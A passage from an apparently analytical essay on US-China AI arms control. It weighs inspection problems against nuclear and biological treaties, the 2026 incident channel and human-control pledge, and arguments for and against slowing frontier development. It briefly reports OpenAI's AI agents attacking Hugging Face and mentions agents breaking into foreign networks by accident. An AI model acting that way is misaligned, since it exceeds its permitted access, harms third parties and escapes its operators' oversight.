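Arms control later succeeded by limiting tests and weapons that each side could already monitor. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how many inspections a ban would need. In 1972 the two superpowers limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. They didn't agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987.

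These limits often moved the competition to activities they didn't cover. The Americans and Soviets carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. After 1972 they put more warheads on each missile. An agreement that limited large training runs could similarly lead developers to put more effort into small ones.

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as an example of rivals restraining themselves because they recognised a shared danger. The convention also shows the risk of agreements without inspection, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

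Nuclear rivals could also tolerate some cheating. A state with 1,000 well-protected missiles can still retaliate if its rival hides another 50. If Fearon is right that AI can't defeat nuclear deterrence, an AI agreement could survive small violations too. But if one hidden project could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

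In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise to make, because neither country is known to have wanted to give up that control and the promise didn't include inspections. Several other nuclear powers have offered similar assurances, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of these states would honour them.

Wider talks on military AI have produced less. A UN expert group in Geneva has met on autonomous weapons since 2017, but it works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted in the UN General Assembly for further talks, and Russia was one of three that voted against. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed principles for military AI, but the United States and China declined to join them, according to Reuters. None of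 these efforts would slow frontier development, because they concern what armed forces do with AI they already have.

The two governments made more progress with each other in September 2026. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", where "super intelligence" means AI of any kind. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called it an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*,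 2026).

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, Washington could tell Beijing that it hadn't ordered an attack. But Washington might not yet know that the company's agents were responsible. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had disclosed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

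On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, said he expected the two countries to share their best ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in charge, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests could make both countries' models safer without either country revealing how it builds them.

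It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, which could count as an exchange. But accounts of the summit don't describe a separate session in which officials compared tests or agreed on rules for the incident channel.

The clearest result from Shenzhen concerned military use. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. China's news agency reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

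Bessent's wording leaves open which decisions the rule would cover and how much a person would have to do. A rule for all military decisions would cover a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, while a rule for major actions might not cover a drone that kills one person. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies the evidence for an hour or presses a button after 20 seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He added that the Chinese military wants AI partly to decide faster than its enemies, which gives it a reason to keep human involvement short.

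Bessent also treated human control as separate from the AI race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We must stay ahead." An agreement on human control limits how armed forces use AI, so both countries can comply with it and still develop frontier models as fast as they like.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, which may eventually go further. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one analyst quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said this left Trump less room to carry out his promises to China. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

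### Calls for a slower pace

In a July 2026 letter, some AI company employees who build frontier AI asked for slower development. Employees can refuse to work on a model, but they have little say in how an army uses it once it is finished.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate their pace, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But evaluators slow a company down only if it acts on their findings, and neither company promised to move at a particular pace. The first two steps apply to developers, so they wouldn't limit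 how armed forces use existing models.

Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, once urged Congress to worry about China's spending on AI. In an essay on 22 November, he warned that people could lose control of superintelligence. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", VOA reports. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared the essay and went further, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

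On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord isn't legally enforceable, doesn't limit the speed of development, and doesn't cover the Pentagon. An auditor might examine how OpenAI tests a model before selling it to the armed forces, but would need the government's permission to see what happens on a classified network.

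On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. In Shenzhen, VOA reports, he again opposed rules that would "control or stifle" it and called it "almost completely good". But he also told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as the rules didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements are compatible if he wants rules on testing and use that don't slow development.

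In June, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in Congress to preserve human judgment and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. The bills have not passed, and they would not bind China.

### The case against slowing down

A state that slows down alone may fall behind without making anyone safer. In the first table, it gets 30 instead of 50, and both states face the full danger of the rival's acceleration. Until inspectors can check classified projects, even a signed agreement could leave an honest state in this position, as the biological weapons treaty did.

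Bessent adds that American companies have to stay ahead to defend the country against attacks from Chinese models. He overstated the Chinese threat when he told CNBC that every AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws that an attacker's model would miss, and a slowdown that only Americans respected would remove that advantage.

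Delay could also lead to preventable deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that well-aligned AGI might cure diseases and make economies grow much faster. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI could eventually prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about 600,000 more deaths. Even counting only the eight billion people alive today, a year's delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. But nobody can estimate the effect of a delay that precisely, and opponents of slowing think it could increase the risk, because alignment researchers would have to wait for the models they need to study and the uncertain period that worries Kreps would last longer.

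The companies asking for a slower pace may have selfish reasons too. A limit on new training runs would protect today's leaders from newcomers, much as a freeze between countries would protect the American lead. Enforcing the limit worldwide would require an authority with access to every large data centre, and a government could misuse that access to spy on companies or crush competitors. Trump's objection to "globalist" regulation therefore has some merit, though it applies less to an agreement that two countries negotiate and enforce themselves.

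A pause might also be followed by a dangerous jump. Suppose developers stop large training runs for two years but keep buying chips, and the compute available for training grows fivefold a year. When the pause ends, they could train a model with 25 times as much compute as the last one, without having studied any models in between. Governments could avoid this by raising the limit gradually, or by limiting chips as well as training, but limiting chips would require inspectors to find smuggled and rented chips.
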